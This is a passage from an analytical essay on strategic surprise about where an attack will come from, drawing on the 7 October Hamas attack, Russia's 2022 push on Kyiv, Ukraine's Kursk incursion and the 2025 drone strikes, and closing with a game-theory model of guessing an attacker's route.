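Israel's border with the Gaza Strip is only about forty miles long, much shorter than the two coasts North Korea had to watch in 1950. By 2023 Israel had fenced all of it and obtained a copy of the plan for crossing it drawn up by Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement that had ruled Gaza since 2007. On 7 October Hamas broke through in more than a hundred places. The attackers killed about 1,200 people, most of them civilians, and took 251 hostages back to Gaza.

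Most of what the public knows about the Israeli side comes from the Israel Defense Forces' (IDF) investigations of itself. The IDF published a summary of its findings in February 2025. That November, a panel under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, reported on 25 of the inquiries. In July 2026 another retired general, Roni Numa, was still investigating how officers had handled the captured plan. According to Ynet's *‘Can you guarantee it won't happen again?’*, some people inside the military think the findings contradict one another, and the officer who commanded the Gaza Division that day still denies that the division collapsed.

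The military inquiries did not judge politicians. A state commission of inquiry could, but Israel has not yet set one up. Parliament backed a bill to create one by 65 votes to 50 in a preliminary reading (Karmel, *Knesset advances bill establishing state commission of inquiry into October 7 failures*).

### What the barrier could stop

In the Gaza war of 2014, Hamas fighters used tunnels to come up on the Israeli side of the border. Israel responded with a new barrier, finished in 2021, with a steel fence and an underground concrete wall. Cameras, radar and remotely operated guns covered the ground in front of it. According to The Times of Israel's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel*, the IDF's investigators later found that the army had meant the fence to deal with rioting crowds and to delay or disrupt small groups of infiltrators, not to stop a large invasion.

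A fence of this kind delays intruders for some minutes while soldiers spot them, fire on them and drive to the place, so it is of little use unless soldiers are close enough to arrive in time. The investigators likewise concluded that the fence needs surveillance, firepower and troops together, and loses much of its value if any one is missing. But the IDF had trusted the fence so much that it had reduced the number of troops behind it.

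### The worst case and the attack

Accounts differ on what the planners treated as the worst case. *Israel's army admits failures on Oct. 7* (Goldenberg, 2025) reports that a military official told the Associated Press they had imagined a ground attack from up to eight points on the border. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall': IDF dismissed repeated warnings* describes the most extreme scenario of Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for Gaza, as a surprise attack by several dozen men at six to eight points. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* describes an attack by about 70 men from two places. All three accounts describe a raid, though their figures may come from different documents.

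According to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*, the IDF counted about 5,500 attackers that day, nearly eighty times as many as in Zitun's version of the worst case. They came through 114 breaches in the fence, in seven boats and on six paragliders, under cover of 3,889 rockets and 57 drones. The attack began at 6:29 a.m. on a Saturday that was also the Jewish holiday of Simchat Torah, when the units on the border were at half strength.

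The soldiers had trained for the attack the planners expected. In *IDF probe*, Ben Kimon (2026) describes a ten-month inquiry into the fighting at Paga, a border outpost where 18 people died. The infantry there had never drilled for a large-scale assault and lacked the equipment and prepared defences to meet one. Their commanders died early, and the soldiers fought on for hours before help came. According to Zitun, the air force also had no plan for repelling a mass ground attack.

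### Why Israel was looking elsewhere

For years Israel had treated Gaza as a secondary front. Its main concerns were Iran and Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed militia in Lebanon, which had a much larger arsenal than Hamas. Violence was also rising in the West Bank. Zitun reports that about three months before the attack, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ordered the military to concentrate on Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank and to keep Gaza calm. This ranking was defensible because a war with Hezbollah would probably have done Israel more damage than a war with Hamas alone.

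Miri Eisin, a retired Israeli intelligence officer, has said that many people had been waiting for years for a very similar attack, but by Hezbollah in the north rather than from Gaza.

In Gaza, the General Staff worried most about rockets. It estimated that Hamas had about 15,000, thousands of which could reach Tel Aviv, and it assigned most of its intelligence resources in Gaza to finding them. Tunnels were its second concern. Weiss (2025), in *IDF internal report shows false assumptions, outdated strategies made Israel vulnerable*, identifies the assumption that Hamas would concentrate on underground warfare as a major factor in the failure. The army also wrongly believed that it had destroyed significant parts of the tunnel network in the May 2021 war.

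Both concerns reflected how Hamas had fought before. But since 2014 Israel had built an underground wall, which gave Hamas a reason to attack above ground. According to Zitun, that is why it developed tactics that bypassed the tunnels. The planners who still focused on tunnels had not accounted for the effect of their own barrier, much as the invented staff in the opening example overlooked its own eight brigades when it compared the roads.

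### Jericho Wall

Israeli intelligence had reports of a Hamas plan to break through the Gaza Division's defences as early as 2016 and 2017, according to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس*, an Arabic account of Numa's first findings. It obtained an outline in 2018 and a much more detailed version, which Israeli officers called Jericho Wall, in May 2022. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, the detailed plan called for rockets to cover an assault on bases and villages while drones and snipers disabled the cameras and fighters crossed the border on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider. Hamas did nearly all of this on 7 October.

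At a General Staff meeting in July 2022, Yaron Finkelman, then head of the Operations Division, ordered preparations for a war based on the plan, but Zitun reports that nobody took any action. A Southern Command document from that November had one page, out of about sixty, on the possibility of a large attack above ground, which it called a "raid" and not an "invasion".

Information about the plan also failed to reach some senior officers. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, heard of Jericho Wall only after the war had begun, although he had previously headed both Military Intelligence and Southern Command. Finkelman's successor at the Operations Division was never briefed on it, according to Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan*. Some senior officers who read the plan in its last year did not know that its core dated from 2018. People familiar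 with the discussions told Ynet that Southern Command might have asked for more troops had it known. Although they said this in hindsight, it is a reasonable point, because an organisation is more likely to intend to use a plan it has refined for five years than one set out in a single ambitious paper, which may be wishful thinking.

### Why officers dismissed the plan

Officers set the plan aside on the grounds that Hamas did not want a war and could not carry out such an attack. Israeli intelligence believed that the 2021 war had deterred Hamas, and that its leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, was a pragmatist who did not want a major escalation, according to FDD (2025), a Washington research institute. Hamas had stayed out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, a smaller Palestinian group, in August 2022 and May 2023. Most senior officers who discussed Jericho Wall took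 it as a framework for building up forces over time. This was understandable, since armies often write plans for things they cannot yet do.

Hamas encouraged the belief that it did not want to fight. According to Wirtz in Military Strategy Magazine, its leaders discussed the attack through couriers or secure landlines, and used systems they knew Israel could listen to to talk about a decision not to resume fighting. Hamas also stayed out of the fighting in 2022 and 2023, which was as consistent with saving its strength as with wanting quiet.

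Wirtz sees Handel's paradox of risk in how Israel judged Hamas's capability. Israeli officials rightly judged that Hamas could not fight its way through an alert army, and the IDF had no plan for a large surprise attack from Gaza.

### The people who raised the alarm

In the months before the attack, soldiers watching the border cameras saw Hamas fighters digging holes, placing explosives and practising on a mock fence. Weeks before the attack, border guards sent Southern Command's top intelligence officer a classified warning that Hamas was training to blow up border posts at several places and take over kibbutzim (farming villages) near the fence, according to The Conversation's *How new reports reveal Israeli intelligence underestimated Hamas and other key weaknesses*. Senior officers read such reports as signs of ordinary Hamas activity.

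The best-known warning came from a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, whom the press calls V. In July 2023 she reported that a Hamas exercise looked like a rehearsal of Jericho Wall. Shortly before the attack she wrote to senior intelligence officers that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel answered her warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me", according to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American research organisation. According to Lawfare, another report from the weeks before the attack warned that Hamas meant to take 200 to 250 hostages, very close to the number it took.

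These warnings are hard to reconcile with an IDF finding from February 2025, quoted by Zitun, that nobody had detected "any sign of this event in advance, not even at the lowest intelligence level". The investigators may have meant that nobody had predicted the date. Nine months later, Turgeman's panel was more critical, finding that the intelligence "could and should have led to an alert", according to JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*.

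Warning of the attack's date would have been difficult. The Jerusalem Post reported that Hamas came close to launching the attack in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023, and that the IDF learned of this only during the war, from captured documents and prisoners. An analyst who correctly warned in April 2023 that an attack was close would have seen nothing happen, and might have lost credibility as Elazar did after May 1973.

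The last warning signs appeared the night before the attack, when from about nine in the evening Israeli intelligence noticed preparations for rocket fire, Hamas men going into tunnels, and dozens of Israeli SIM cards being activated inside Gaza. Finkelman, who by then led Southern Command, had concluded in 2022 that Hamas could achieve surprise if it disguised its preparations as a drill or if Israelis attributed them to Hamas's fear of an Israeli attack. In a telephone conference at three in the morning, he explained the activity in these two ways, according to Zitun, and nobody reinforced the border.

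### Cameras and remote guns

The barrier had remotely controlled machine guns mounted in towers. Soldiers in control rooms watched the camera feeds, chose the targets and fired the guns, which are often wrongly called automated. Soldiers in the same rooms also directed patrols, so a few observers could cover long stretches of fence that would otherwise have needed many more troops.

In the first minutes of the attack, Hamas used drones and snipers against the cameras, the guns and the communication towers that connected them to the control rooms. Observers who lost their camera feeds could not aim the guns or tell patrols where the fence was open. Hamas fighters also attacked the bases, then moved to the main road junctions, where they ambushed reinforcements and killed senior officers. The Gaza Division, which was responsible for reporting on the border, collapsed within hours.

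Headquarters took some time to understand this. Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025) reports the finding that the division's collapse prevented an accurate picture of the attack and delayed reinforcements. Ynet describes an internal report in which investigators estimated that hundreds of soldiers who arrived at eleven in the morning could have reached the border by nine. Hamas took most of the hostages and killed most of its victims in the first three hours.

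The cameras thus failed as a defence, but they had worked well as a source of warning, because the observers had seen the rehearsals through them. Critics who blame Israel's reliance on technology tend to confuse these two uses. Their criticism of the defence is fair, because one method of attack disabled the army's cameras and guns and cut off its reports at the same moment, and there were too few soldiers nearby to take over. More soldiers at the fence would have given commanders a second source of information as well as more rifles.

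The case is less clear for intelligence. Numa said in July 2026 that he was shocked to find units that had thought speech-to-text software could replace Arabic-speaking listeners who understood the culture, according to Israel National News. Such listeners might have caught a change of tone that a transcript would miss. But Al-Araby Al-Jadeed reports that his own team's early findings were that the military had enough information and misinterpreted it. Itai Shapira, an Israeli reserve colonel, suggests a possible link between the two problems in an essay for the Modern War Institute. He thinks plentiful data and advanced sensors give intelligence agencies an illusion of certainty about what an enemy intends.

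### The devil's advocate

Israeli Military Intelligence already had a department meant to challenge such certainty by contradicting the assessments of its other branches. A commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat recommended creating this devil's advocate after the surprise attack of 1973, and it began work in 1974. Israelis nickname it Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase that Al Majalla translates as "the opposite turned out to be true".

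In September 2023 the head of the department did what Agranat's commission had wanted. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because its rival in the West Bank, the Palestinian Authority, was showing signs of recovery and Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia. He sent this warning in writing to decision-makers in the army and the government on 21 and 26 September, and presented it at two intelligence meetings on the 26th and 27th, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. The newspaper's account rests on a letter he wrote that December, after events had proved him right, but many people had received his notes and could have contradicted him.

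By 2023 the department had only a handful of staff, according to The Cipher Brief's *One year later lessons from Israel's October 7 intelligence failures*. Its duty to argue the opposite view may also have made it less persuasive, because colleagues learned little from the mere fact that it disagreed. They had to judge the argument itself, and they were already sure that Hamas wanted quiet. Brenner expects people who have already made up their minds to disregard AI-generated warnings in much the same way.

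The officer, by his own summary, challenged the prevailing view of what Hamas wanted but did not say where or how it would strike. A general who accepted his argument could still have expected rockets and prepared the air defences. V described the method of attack in her warning, but she was too junior to present it at the meetings where the officer spoke. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone combined his argument about Hamas's motive with her description of its plan.

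Southern Command tried a second remedy that month by setting up "red teams" of officers to test its assumptions about Hamas and the protests then taking place at the fence. At the end of September the teams largely agreed with the prevailing view that Sinwar was acting pragmatically, and their further conclusions were due in November. Investigators later found that Hamas had used the protests as cover for placing explosives along the barrier.

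The devil's advocate reached the right conclusion but failed to persuade others. The red teams reached the wrong conclusion even though they were free to disagree, so a rule requiring someone to disagree would not have helped them. The Cipher Brief recommends training all analysts to compare competing explanations, so that doubt does not depend on one office. That seems sensible, although analysts can only compare the explanations they think of. A simpler rule might have helped more. Commanders could have agreed beforehand to take a few small precautions, such as waking the outposts and moving up some helicopters, whenever certain signs appeared, whatever they believed about Hamas's intentions. The SIM cards and the movement into the tunnels would then have triggered some response that night.

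### An error about direction?

Many Israeli accounts say Israel was surprised on 7 October because it misjudged Hamas's intentions and capabilities, and that misjudging the direction of attack played little part. The American policy institute NIPP (2024) argues that Israeli intelligence knew of the attack scenario in 1973 but analysed it badly, whereas in 2023 neither the intelligence services nor the leadership expected the scenario at all. Intelligence officials told The Jerusalem Post that the main failure was that the whole country, including its politicians, had not considered a mass invasion. These officials had an interest in spreading the blame, and some of their colleagues had considered such an invasion, but they were right that most senior officers had not.

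The captured plan supports this reading. It described a surface attack from Gaza against the Gaza Division, but knowing the direction did not lead anyone in the IDF to move troops. Stalin, by contrast, rejected the Reichel papers in 1942 because he expected a larger attack somewhere else. Hamas also attacked along most of the border at once, so the IDF had no particular stretch it should have guarded instead of another.

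Israel did misjudge direction at the level of the whole country. It had one army for several fronts, and it kept the Gaza border lightly defended because it expected the worst attack from Lebanon. But it had ranked the fronts by what it thought each enemy wanted and could do, so the misplaced troops resulted largely from misjudging Hamas. This makes Gaza a weaker example of a directional error than Moscow in 1942 or the Ardennes.

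Of the three biases, the discounting of risky approaches has the strongest support. Officers called Hamas's plan unrealistic and imaginary, and those who trusted deterrence believed Hamas would not attack because Israel's response would do it too much harm. This bias explains only part of the error, because planners also underestimated how many men Hamas could send and how fast they could breach a fence. The rational-axis assumption played a smaller role, in the continued attention to tunnels.

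Mirror-imaging, the usual explanation, probably played some part in the hope that governing Gaza had taught Hamas to prefer economic improvement to war. But Raad Saad, the Hamas operations chief who had turned Sinwar's idea into a detailed plan, opposed carrying it out. According to Ynet, he expected Israel's response to devastate Gaza and bring Hamas down, and he lost his post over the dispute. Israeli analysts who thought a Hamas commander would reason this way were right about Saad, as Allied staffs had been right about Rundstedt in 1944, but in both cases someone else made the decision.

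## Ukraine and Kursk, 2022 to 2025: both sides were surprised by direction

Twenty months before Hamas broke through the Gaza fence, Ukraine's generals also had a detailed warning. Their Western partners told them that Russia's main target would be Kyiv, but the generals expected the main effort in Donbas, the eastern region where their army had been fighting since 2014. On 24 February 2022 the main effort came from the north, towards the capital. In August 2024 Ukraine surprised Russia in turn by invading its Kursk region. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones struck Russian air bases from a direction that the bases' defences did not cover.

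### What the allies said about Kyiv

*Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) reports that in October 2021 American intelligence officials judged that the Russians believed they could "take Kyiv in seventy-two hours". According to *How CIA and MI6 warned of Russian invasion*, a summary of a Guardian article on the news site Censor.net, British officials noticed that Russian units sent to Belarus for an exercise that autumn had stayed there with large stocks of ammunition. The summary also says that in the first half of January 2022 the Americans learned that Russian troops would invade from several directions, including Belarus, and that airborne forces would land at Hostomel airport, near Kyiv. Both predictions proved correct.

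The dates were less reliable. American officials thought an invasion likely on 20 January, and President Biden told allies that it could come on 16 February. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv for talks when the invasion began. He later said that the Americans and British had got the timing right after getting it wrong earlier.

Much of western Europe doubted that Russia would invade at all. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said his country's services had thought conquering Ukraine would have "a monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. French military intelligence changed its mind only on the evening before the attack. The French were right about the cost. By August 2023 American officials privately put Russian casualties at 300,000, including 120,000 dead. But the French had assumed that Vladimir Putin would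 weigh the cost as they did, an error Gustafson and his co-authors call mirror-imaging.

For *Blinded by Bias* (2025), a study for The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues interviewed 44 officials at NATO headquarters and in five member countries. They list twelve allies, including France, Germany and Italy, that thought a full-scale invasion unlikely until very late. They found it was widely believed in Paris that a large war was irrational and therefore improbable. In the preface, the historian Beatrice Heuser adds that continental governments distrusted American and British intelligence because it had been wrong about Iraq's weapons two decades earlier.

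### Why Ukraine's generals expected the attack in Donbas

The best account of Ukrainian thinking is *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research organisation. Two of the four authors took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions, one of them as a lieutenant general. They had access to General Staff data, much of it still secret, and ask readers to treat the report as testimony.

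Until a few days before the invasion, Ukraine's intelligence services thought Russia would most likely spend months destabilising the country and then attack in early summer, mainly in Donbas. The most dangerous possibility they saw was an intense offensive in Donbas in late February. They knew about the Russian troops north of Kyiv but judged them too few to surround and capture the city, and the terrain there was very bad for a major attack. They concluded that the northern force was a diversion meant to draw Ukrainian troops out of Donbas.

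Intercepted messages seemed to confirm this. The Russian soldiers in Belarus did not believe they were going to war and were not preparing for heavy fighting. Western governments kept warning about Kyiv, but nothing the Ukrainians intercepted from the Russian units matched the warnings. Ukrainian analysts took this as a sign that the threat to Kyiv was part of an influence campaign.

The soldiers didn't know about the invasion plan because Moscow had kept it from them. Even deputy heads of branches in the Russian General Staff learned of the invasion only days beforehand, and most units received their orders in the last 24 hours. The Germans had similarly withheld their plans from field commanders before the Ardennes.

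The Ukrainian analysts were also right that the northern force was too small to take a defended capital. The Russian planners did not expect the capital to be defended, because surveys by the FSB, the security service, had led them to believe that most Ukrainians were apathetic and distrusted their leaders. They planned for special services agents to kill or capture the government and for fast columns to isolate the city, and they expected the army to be mopping up within ten days. On 24 January a group of Ukrainian military experts had called an invasion to take most or all of the country "an adventure with no chance of success", according to The Moscow Times (2024). Like Eisenhower and Bradley in 1944, they correctly judged the enemy's plan to be unsound, but the enemy attacked anyway.

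Ukraine's generals had good reasons to keep troops in Donbas. Ten brigades held the whole front line there, about 20 kilometres each, and Russia planned to encircle them. When the attack on Kyiv failed, Russia did turn to the Donbas offensive the generals had feared most. But losing Kyiv could have ended the war, so the stakes alone would have justified a stronger guard around the city, as they did at Moscow in 1942.

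### Twelve to one

About seven hours before the invasion, the Ukrainian command recognised that the main effort would come from Gomel, a region of Belarus north of Kyiv, and ordered troops to move. Many were still on the road when the Russians crossed the border. Zabrodskyi and colleagues describe the position on four of the main axes:

| Axis | Russian aim | Ukrainian forces at the start | Outcome by early April |
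|---|---|---|---|
| Gomel to Kyiv | Capture the capital from the west bank of the Dnipro (the main effort) | No major formation near the border; one manoeuvre brigade and two artillery brigades in Kyiv | Russian withdrawal |
| Chernihiv to Kyiv | Surround the capital from the east bank | A tank brigade, soon encircled at Chernihiv | Russian withdrawal |
| Donbas | Pin down and encircle about half the army | More than ten brigades | Little Russian progress at the front line |
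| Crimea | Reach the Dnipro bridges and besiege Mariupol | No major units on the approach | Russia held Kherson and Melitopol and was besieging Mariupol |

On the Gomel axis, north of Kyiv, the Russians outnumbered the Ukrainians by twelve to one, even after Ukraine had rushed in new units. Across the whole country, Russia had just over twice as many artillery pieces, 2,433 against 1,176. The twelve-to-one ratio therefore came largely from where the two sides had put their forces.

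### How Ukraine recovered

On the first day, two waves of ten helicopters carried Russian airborne troops to Hostomel. Ukrainian artillery shelled them, and a mechanised counterattack drove them off the airfield. The columns from Belarus were still advancing, and on the second day many Ukrainian officers doubted they could stop them.

The command sent much of its special forces to the Gomel axis. It called up reservists, who quickly formed new battalions near Kyiv, and used the cadets and teachers of its military academies as infantry. One mechanised brigade and the two artillery brigades held in the city supported them. Zabrodskyi and colleagues say the massed fire of the two artillery brigades did more to blunt the attack than the Western anti-tank missiles that received most of the publicity. The defenders also used water-control structures to raise the Irpin, a small river west of the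 city, by 50 to 70 centimetres, making it a serious obstacle.

Ukraine's volunteer Territorial Defence Forces had become a single organisation only in January 2022, and they had light weapons and few working chains of command. The RUSI report says that they often hindered the army at first. At Chernihiv, though, the encircled tank brigade lacked infantry and used territorial units and reservists to hold the city.

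The Russians made it easier for the Ukrainians to recover. The secrecy that had deceived the Ukrainians also left Russian troops short of fuel, food and ammunition. Their maps left out whole towns, and some soldiers arrived without loading their weapons. They drove in columns, crowded onto the same few roads, and came under artillery fire whenever someone reported where they were. Their commanders had no alternative plan. *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine*, an analysis by the American research institute CSIS, dates the start of the withdrawal from Kyiv to around April.

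Zabrodskyi and colleagues think the invasion could have succeeded if the Russians had carried it out competently. A better-prepared force with a twelve-to-one advantage might have reached the centre of Kyiv before the new battalions formed, so the city's defence is weaker evidence for the power of reserves than it seems.

### Uncommitted reserves as a remedy

Suppose the invented staff with twelve brigades had put five in the valley, two on the coast and one in the hills, and kept four in reserve at a crossroads a day's march from all three. The neighbour again sends six brigades into the hills. After a day, five brigades face them there instead of one. If the neighbour had sent the six into the valley, nine would have faced them. The staff does not have to guess the direction of the attack, but the single brigade in the hills has to delay six for a day.

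Ukraine's experience suggests other requirements for a reserve, the first being that the enemy cannot pin it down. The brigades in Donbas made up about half of Ukraine's manoeuvre forces, but they could not serve as a reserve because Russian attacks kept them from moving to Kyiv. The artillery in the city could serve as one because guns with a range of tens of kilometres can switch their fire from one road to another without moving far. This made them useful before anyone knew which road mattered most.

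Trained people can also be a reserve if there are weapons for them. Many soldiers had left the Ukrainian army because of poor pay, so the army was short of specialists but the country had many veterans. Russian planners assumed that Ukraine could raise only 40,000 more troops, apparently because they expected to win before it could raise the rest.

Defenders also need time, and in the south the Ukrainians had little. The national defence plan called for major units on the approach from Crimea, but none were there, and the command had sent some troops from the south towards Kyiv. The Russians took Melitopol and Kherson with hardly any fighting. They met serious resistance only at Mykolaiv, where they tried to go round the city and gave the Ukrainians time to organise more units.

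Troops and ammunition held in reserve are unavailable at the front until the attack comes, and Ukraine did not have plenty of either. Its artillery matched the Russian volume of fire for about six weeks, then began to run out of shells. By June the Russians were firing ten times as much.

### Did an AI system forecast the invasion?

Press reports credit Rhombus Power, an American company, with using AI to forecast Russia's invasion, but not with identifying Kyiv rather than Donbas as the main target. A correct forecast of an invasion would have been useful to officials in Paris or Berlin, but it would have given Ukraine's generals little reason to move a brigade north, because they already thought an offensive was possible and expected it in the east.

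The claim would also be easier to judge if the company's forecasts from the spring of 2021 were public. Russia massed as many as 80,000 troops near Ukraine that April, by Ukrainian estimates, but did not invade. A system that raised the alarm both then and before the 2022 invasion would be less impressive than one that distinguished the two build-ups. American officials did distinguish them, and by January 2022 they also knew of the plan to land at Hostomel.

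### Kursk, August 2024

At about 5:30 a.m. on 6 August 2024, Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region and headed for Sudzha, a small town near the border. They blew paths through the minefields, pushed aside the concrete anti-tank obstacles and bridged the ditches. Just before noon, the Russian defence ministry published a video of General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, visiting troops in a different sector, inside Ukraine. *How Russia looked the wrong way as Ukraine invaded*, a Reuters reconstruction by Trevelyan, Malenko and Stolyarov, found no sign in the video that he knew about the attack.

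Several accounts say that Russian commanders had warning:

- From January 2024, officers on the border warned of a possible Ukrainian breakthrough, and their later warnings named Sudzha as a target, according to documents described by Ostiller (2024), in *Russian commanders warned of plans for Ukraine's Kursk incursion months in advance*.
- About a month before the attack, a report told the military leadership of signs that Ukraine was preparing one, according to Andrei Gurulyov, a Russian member of parliament and former officer.
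- About two weeks before, intelligence reports described Ukrainian troops gathering near the border. Gerasimov and other senior officers probably ignored them and did not tell Putin, according to a source close to the Kremlin whose account to Bloomberg RBC-Ukraine reported.
- In the last days, the command of General Alexander Lapin, who was responsible for security in Kursk, also sent warnings to Moscow, according to Russian military correspondents cited by Grove (2024), in *How a General’s Blunder Left Russia’s Border Vulnerable*.

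Each account has a weakness. Ukrainian soldiers gave the documents to the Guardian, which could not verify them, and Gurulyov and the correspondents spoke when people were looking for someone to blame. But a Ukrainian source, a Russian politician and an unnamed Kremlin insider, who had different motives, all indicated that Moscow had been told. The Moscow Times' *Russian Army Knew of Possible Ukrainian Incursion Into Kursk Months in Advance* (2024) reports that the documents came mostly from a company of the 488th Guards Motorized Rifle Regiment. Grove names the same regiment as the first to resist the Ukrainians. If the documents are genuine, the soldiers who met the attack had been expecting it for months.

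Moscow had heard such reports before, because both sides had massed troops near the border to frighten each other. People familiar with these manoeuvres told Grove that Moscow thought the latest build-up was another bluff. According to the Russian Telegram channels cited by Kyiv Post, Gerasimov accused the intelligence service of alarmism. In May, Ukraine's military intelligence chief had publicly warned that small groups of Russian troops were gathering near Sudzha, so a Ukrainian build-up opposite the town could look defensive. A Ukrainian soldier who took part told Reuters that he had thought it was defensive.

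The operation also looked like a poor gamble because Ukraine was losing ground in the eastern region of Donetsk and needed its troops there. Yohann Michel, a French military analyst, told Reuters that Moscow may well have assumed that Kyiv would not take such a risk. This is an outsider's inference, but it fits the general tendency to discount risky approaches better than it fits mirror-imaging, since the Russian command had itself taken a larger gamble in 2022.

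Disbelief only partly explains the weak defence. Russia was also short of men because it was attacking in Donetsk. The 488th consisted almost entirely of conscripts and had perhaps 10 to 20 armoured vehicles instead of about 120. A Russian general who believed every warning might still have kept his best brigades in Donetsk and accepted some losses in Kursk. But giving priority to Donetsk would not explain why Lapin's troops failed to lay mines and man defensive lines, which other Russian troops had done in southern Ukraine the year before. In the spring Lapin had also dissolved a council through which the army and the security agencies coordinated the border's defence, although Grove says it is unclear whether the council would have helped Moscow organise a coherent response.

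In about a week, Ukraine took an area of Kursk comparable to what Russia had captured in Ukraine since the start of the year, according to the Wilson Center's *Ukraine’s Gains in Kursk Show How Official Loyalty Overrides Truth in Russia*. Ukraine later claimed more than 1,300 square kilometres. Russian forces, with help from North Korean troops, retook Sudzha in March 2025. On 26 April Gerasimov told Putin they had cleared the whole region, which Ukraine denied. Ukraine had held Sudzha for about seven months and a few border villages for a little longer.

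Ukraine had hoped to draw Russian troops away from Donetsk, but the fighting there intensified in the first weeks, so the sceptics in Moscow were partly right about the operation's prospects. Its longer-term effect was on the rest of the border, where the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2024) predicted that Russia would have to commit more troops and equipment, leaving less for its offensives. An attacker can gain in this way even if it loses the ground it took, because the defender now has to guard a direction it used to ignore.

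### Drones from inside Russia, June 2025

On 1 June 2025 small Ukrainian drones attacked several Russian air bases where long-range bombers stood in the open. One base, Belaya, is in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had smuggled the drones into Russia and hidden them under the roofs of wooden cabins on lorries. The lorries parked near the bases, the roofs opened by remote control, and the drones flew out.

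Air defences at a distant base are built to stop aircraft, missiles and large drones flying in from outside the country. Radars along the way can track these, and crews may have hours to prepare. The small drones travelled most of the way by road, in lorries that looked like any others, then flew low for only a few kilometres, which took minutes. They never flew through the belts of radars and missiles between the bases and Ukraine, so distance from the front did not protect the bases as it normally would.

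Jamming could still have stopped drones that depended on a radio link. *How AI with 'nurtured consciousness' could transform warfare* (James and Brahimi, 2025) says that the drones switched to AI-assisted navigation and targeting when Russian jammers cut off satellite navigation and communications. It puts the damage at billions of dollars. The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and perhaps ten of those destroyed.

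Hamas had gone over the ground because Israel had built a wall under it, and the SBU also chose a route that avoided Russia's defences. A mobile reserve like the one at Kyiv would have been useless, because the attack was over before anyone could have sent help. Russia needed hangars, nets and short-range guns already in place at the base, or checks on lorries on the roads. Both are expensive for a country with so many airfields and roads.

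Less than two weeks later, on the night of 12 June, Israel began bombing Iran. Israeli officials said agents had smuggled drones into the country and used them against air defences and missile launchers. According to Shapira's essay for the Modern War Institute, Iran also failed to foresee that Israel would kill its military leaders and nuclear scientists at the start, and probably doubted that the United States would bomb its nuclear sites if negotiations failed. Those were mainly errors about whether and how its enemies would attack. Iran's failure to expect drone attacks from inside the country was an error about direction, and it had had only eleven days to learn from Russia's similar error.

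## Games and experiments on guessing where an opponent will go

In all six cases the defender was out of position when the attack came, and the records often show faulty reasoning behind the mistake. But an attacker who can choose between two routes will sometimes surprise even a defender who reasons perfectly. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's choices, can show how often to expect this.

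### A game with two routes

This game uses the invented country again, without the coast. The neighbour can attack by the easy route, through the valley, or by the hard route, through the hills. The staff has one mobile corps, which can guard only one route. The two sides choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. The table gives the attacker's gain in arbitrary points. The game is zero-sum, so the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

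| | Defender guards the easy route | Defender guards the hard route |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes the easy route | 2 | 10 |
| Attacker takes the hard route | 6 | 0 |

The attacker gains more from the easy route through the valley than from the hills, both when the chosen route is undefended (10 against 6) and when it is defended (2 against 0). A staff that considered only this would put its corps in the valley, and the attacker would go through the hills and gain 6. If the staff foresaw this and moved the corps to the hills, the attacker could go through the valley and gain 10. An opponent who can work out a fixed choice can exploit it, so each side does best to choose at random with set probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

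Suppose the defender guards the easy route with probability *p*. An attacker on the easy route gains 2 points with probability *p* and 10 otherwise, an average of 10 − 8*p*. On the hard route it gains 6 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, an average of 6*p*. The attacker will take whichever route has the higher average, so the defender limits its losses by making the two averages equal, which happens when 10 − 8*p* = 6*p*, or *p* = 5/7. The attacker then averages 30/7, about 4.3 points, on either route.

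The same reasoning gives the attacker's probabilities. If the attacker takes the easy route with probability *q*, the defender loses 6 − 4*q* on average by guarding the easy route and 10*q* by guarding the hard one. These losses are equal when *q* = 3/7, so the attacker takes the hard route 4/7 of the time. When both sides use these probabilities, neither can do better by changing its own, so the game is in equilibrium.

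A defender who plays this game perfectly is in the wrong place with probability 26/49, or 53 per cent of the time. The defender guards the easy route while the attack comes by the hard one with probability 5/7 × 4/7 = 20/49, and the reverse happens with probability 2/7 × 3/7 = 6/49. The attack therefore comes by the hard route in 20 of every 26 such errors. A historian who studied many wars like this would find that most surprises came through the hills, against staffs that had massed in the valley. The staffs would seem to have discounted risky approaches, although none of them had that bias.

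If the defender always guarded the hard route against this attacker, its corps would be in the right place 57 per cent of the time instead of 47. But it would lose 10 points on each remaining error, so its average loss would be the same, and an attacker who noticed the habit would take the easy route every time. A defender that always guarded the easy route would lose 6 points each time to an attacker who noticed. Counting wrong guesses is therefore a poor way to judge a defender, because a good one accepts more minor errors to avoid serious ones.

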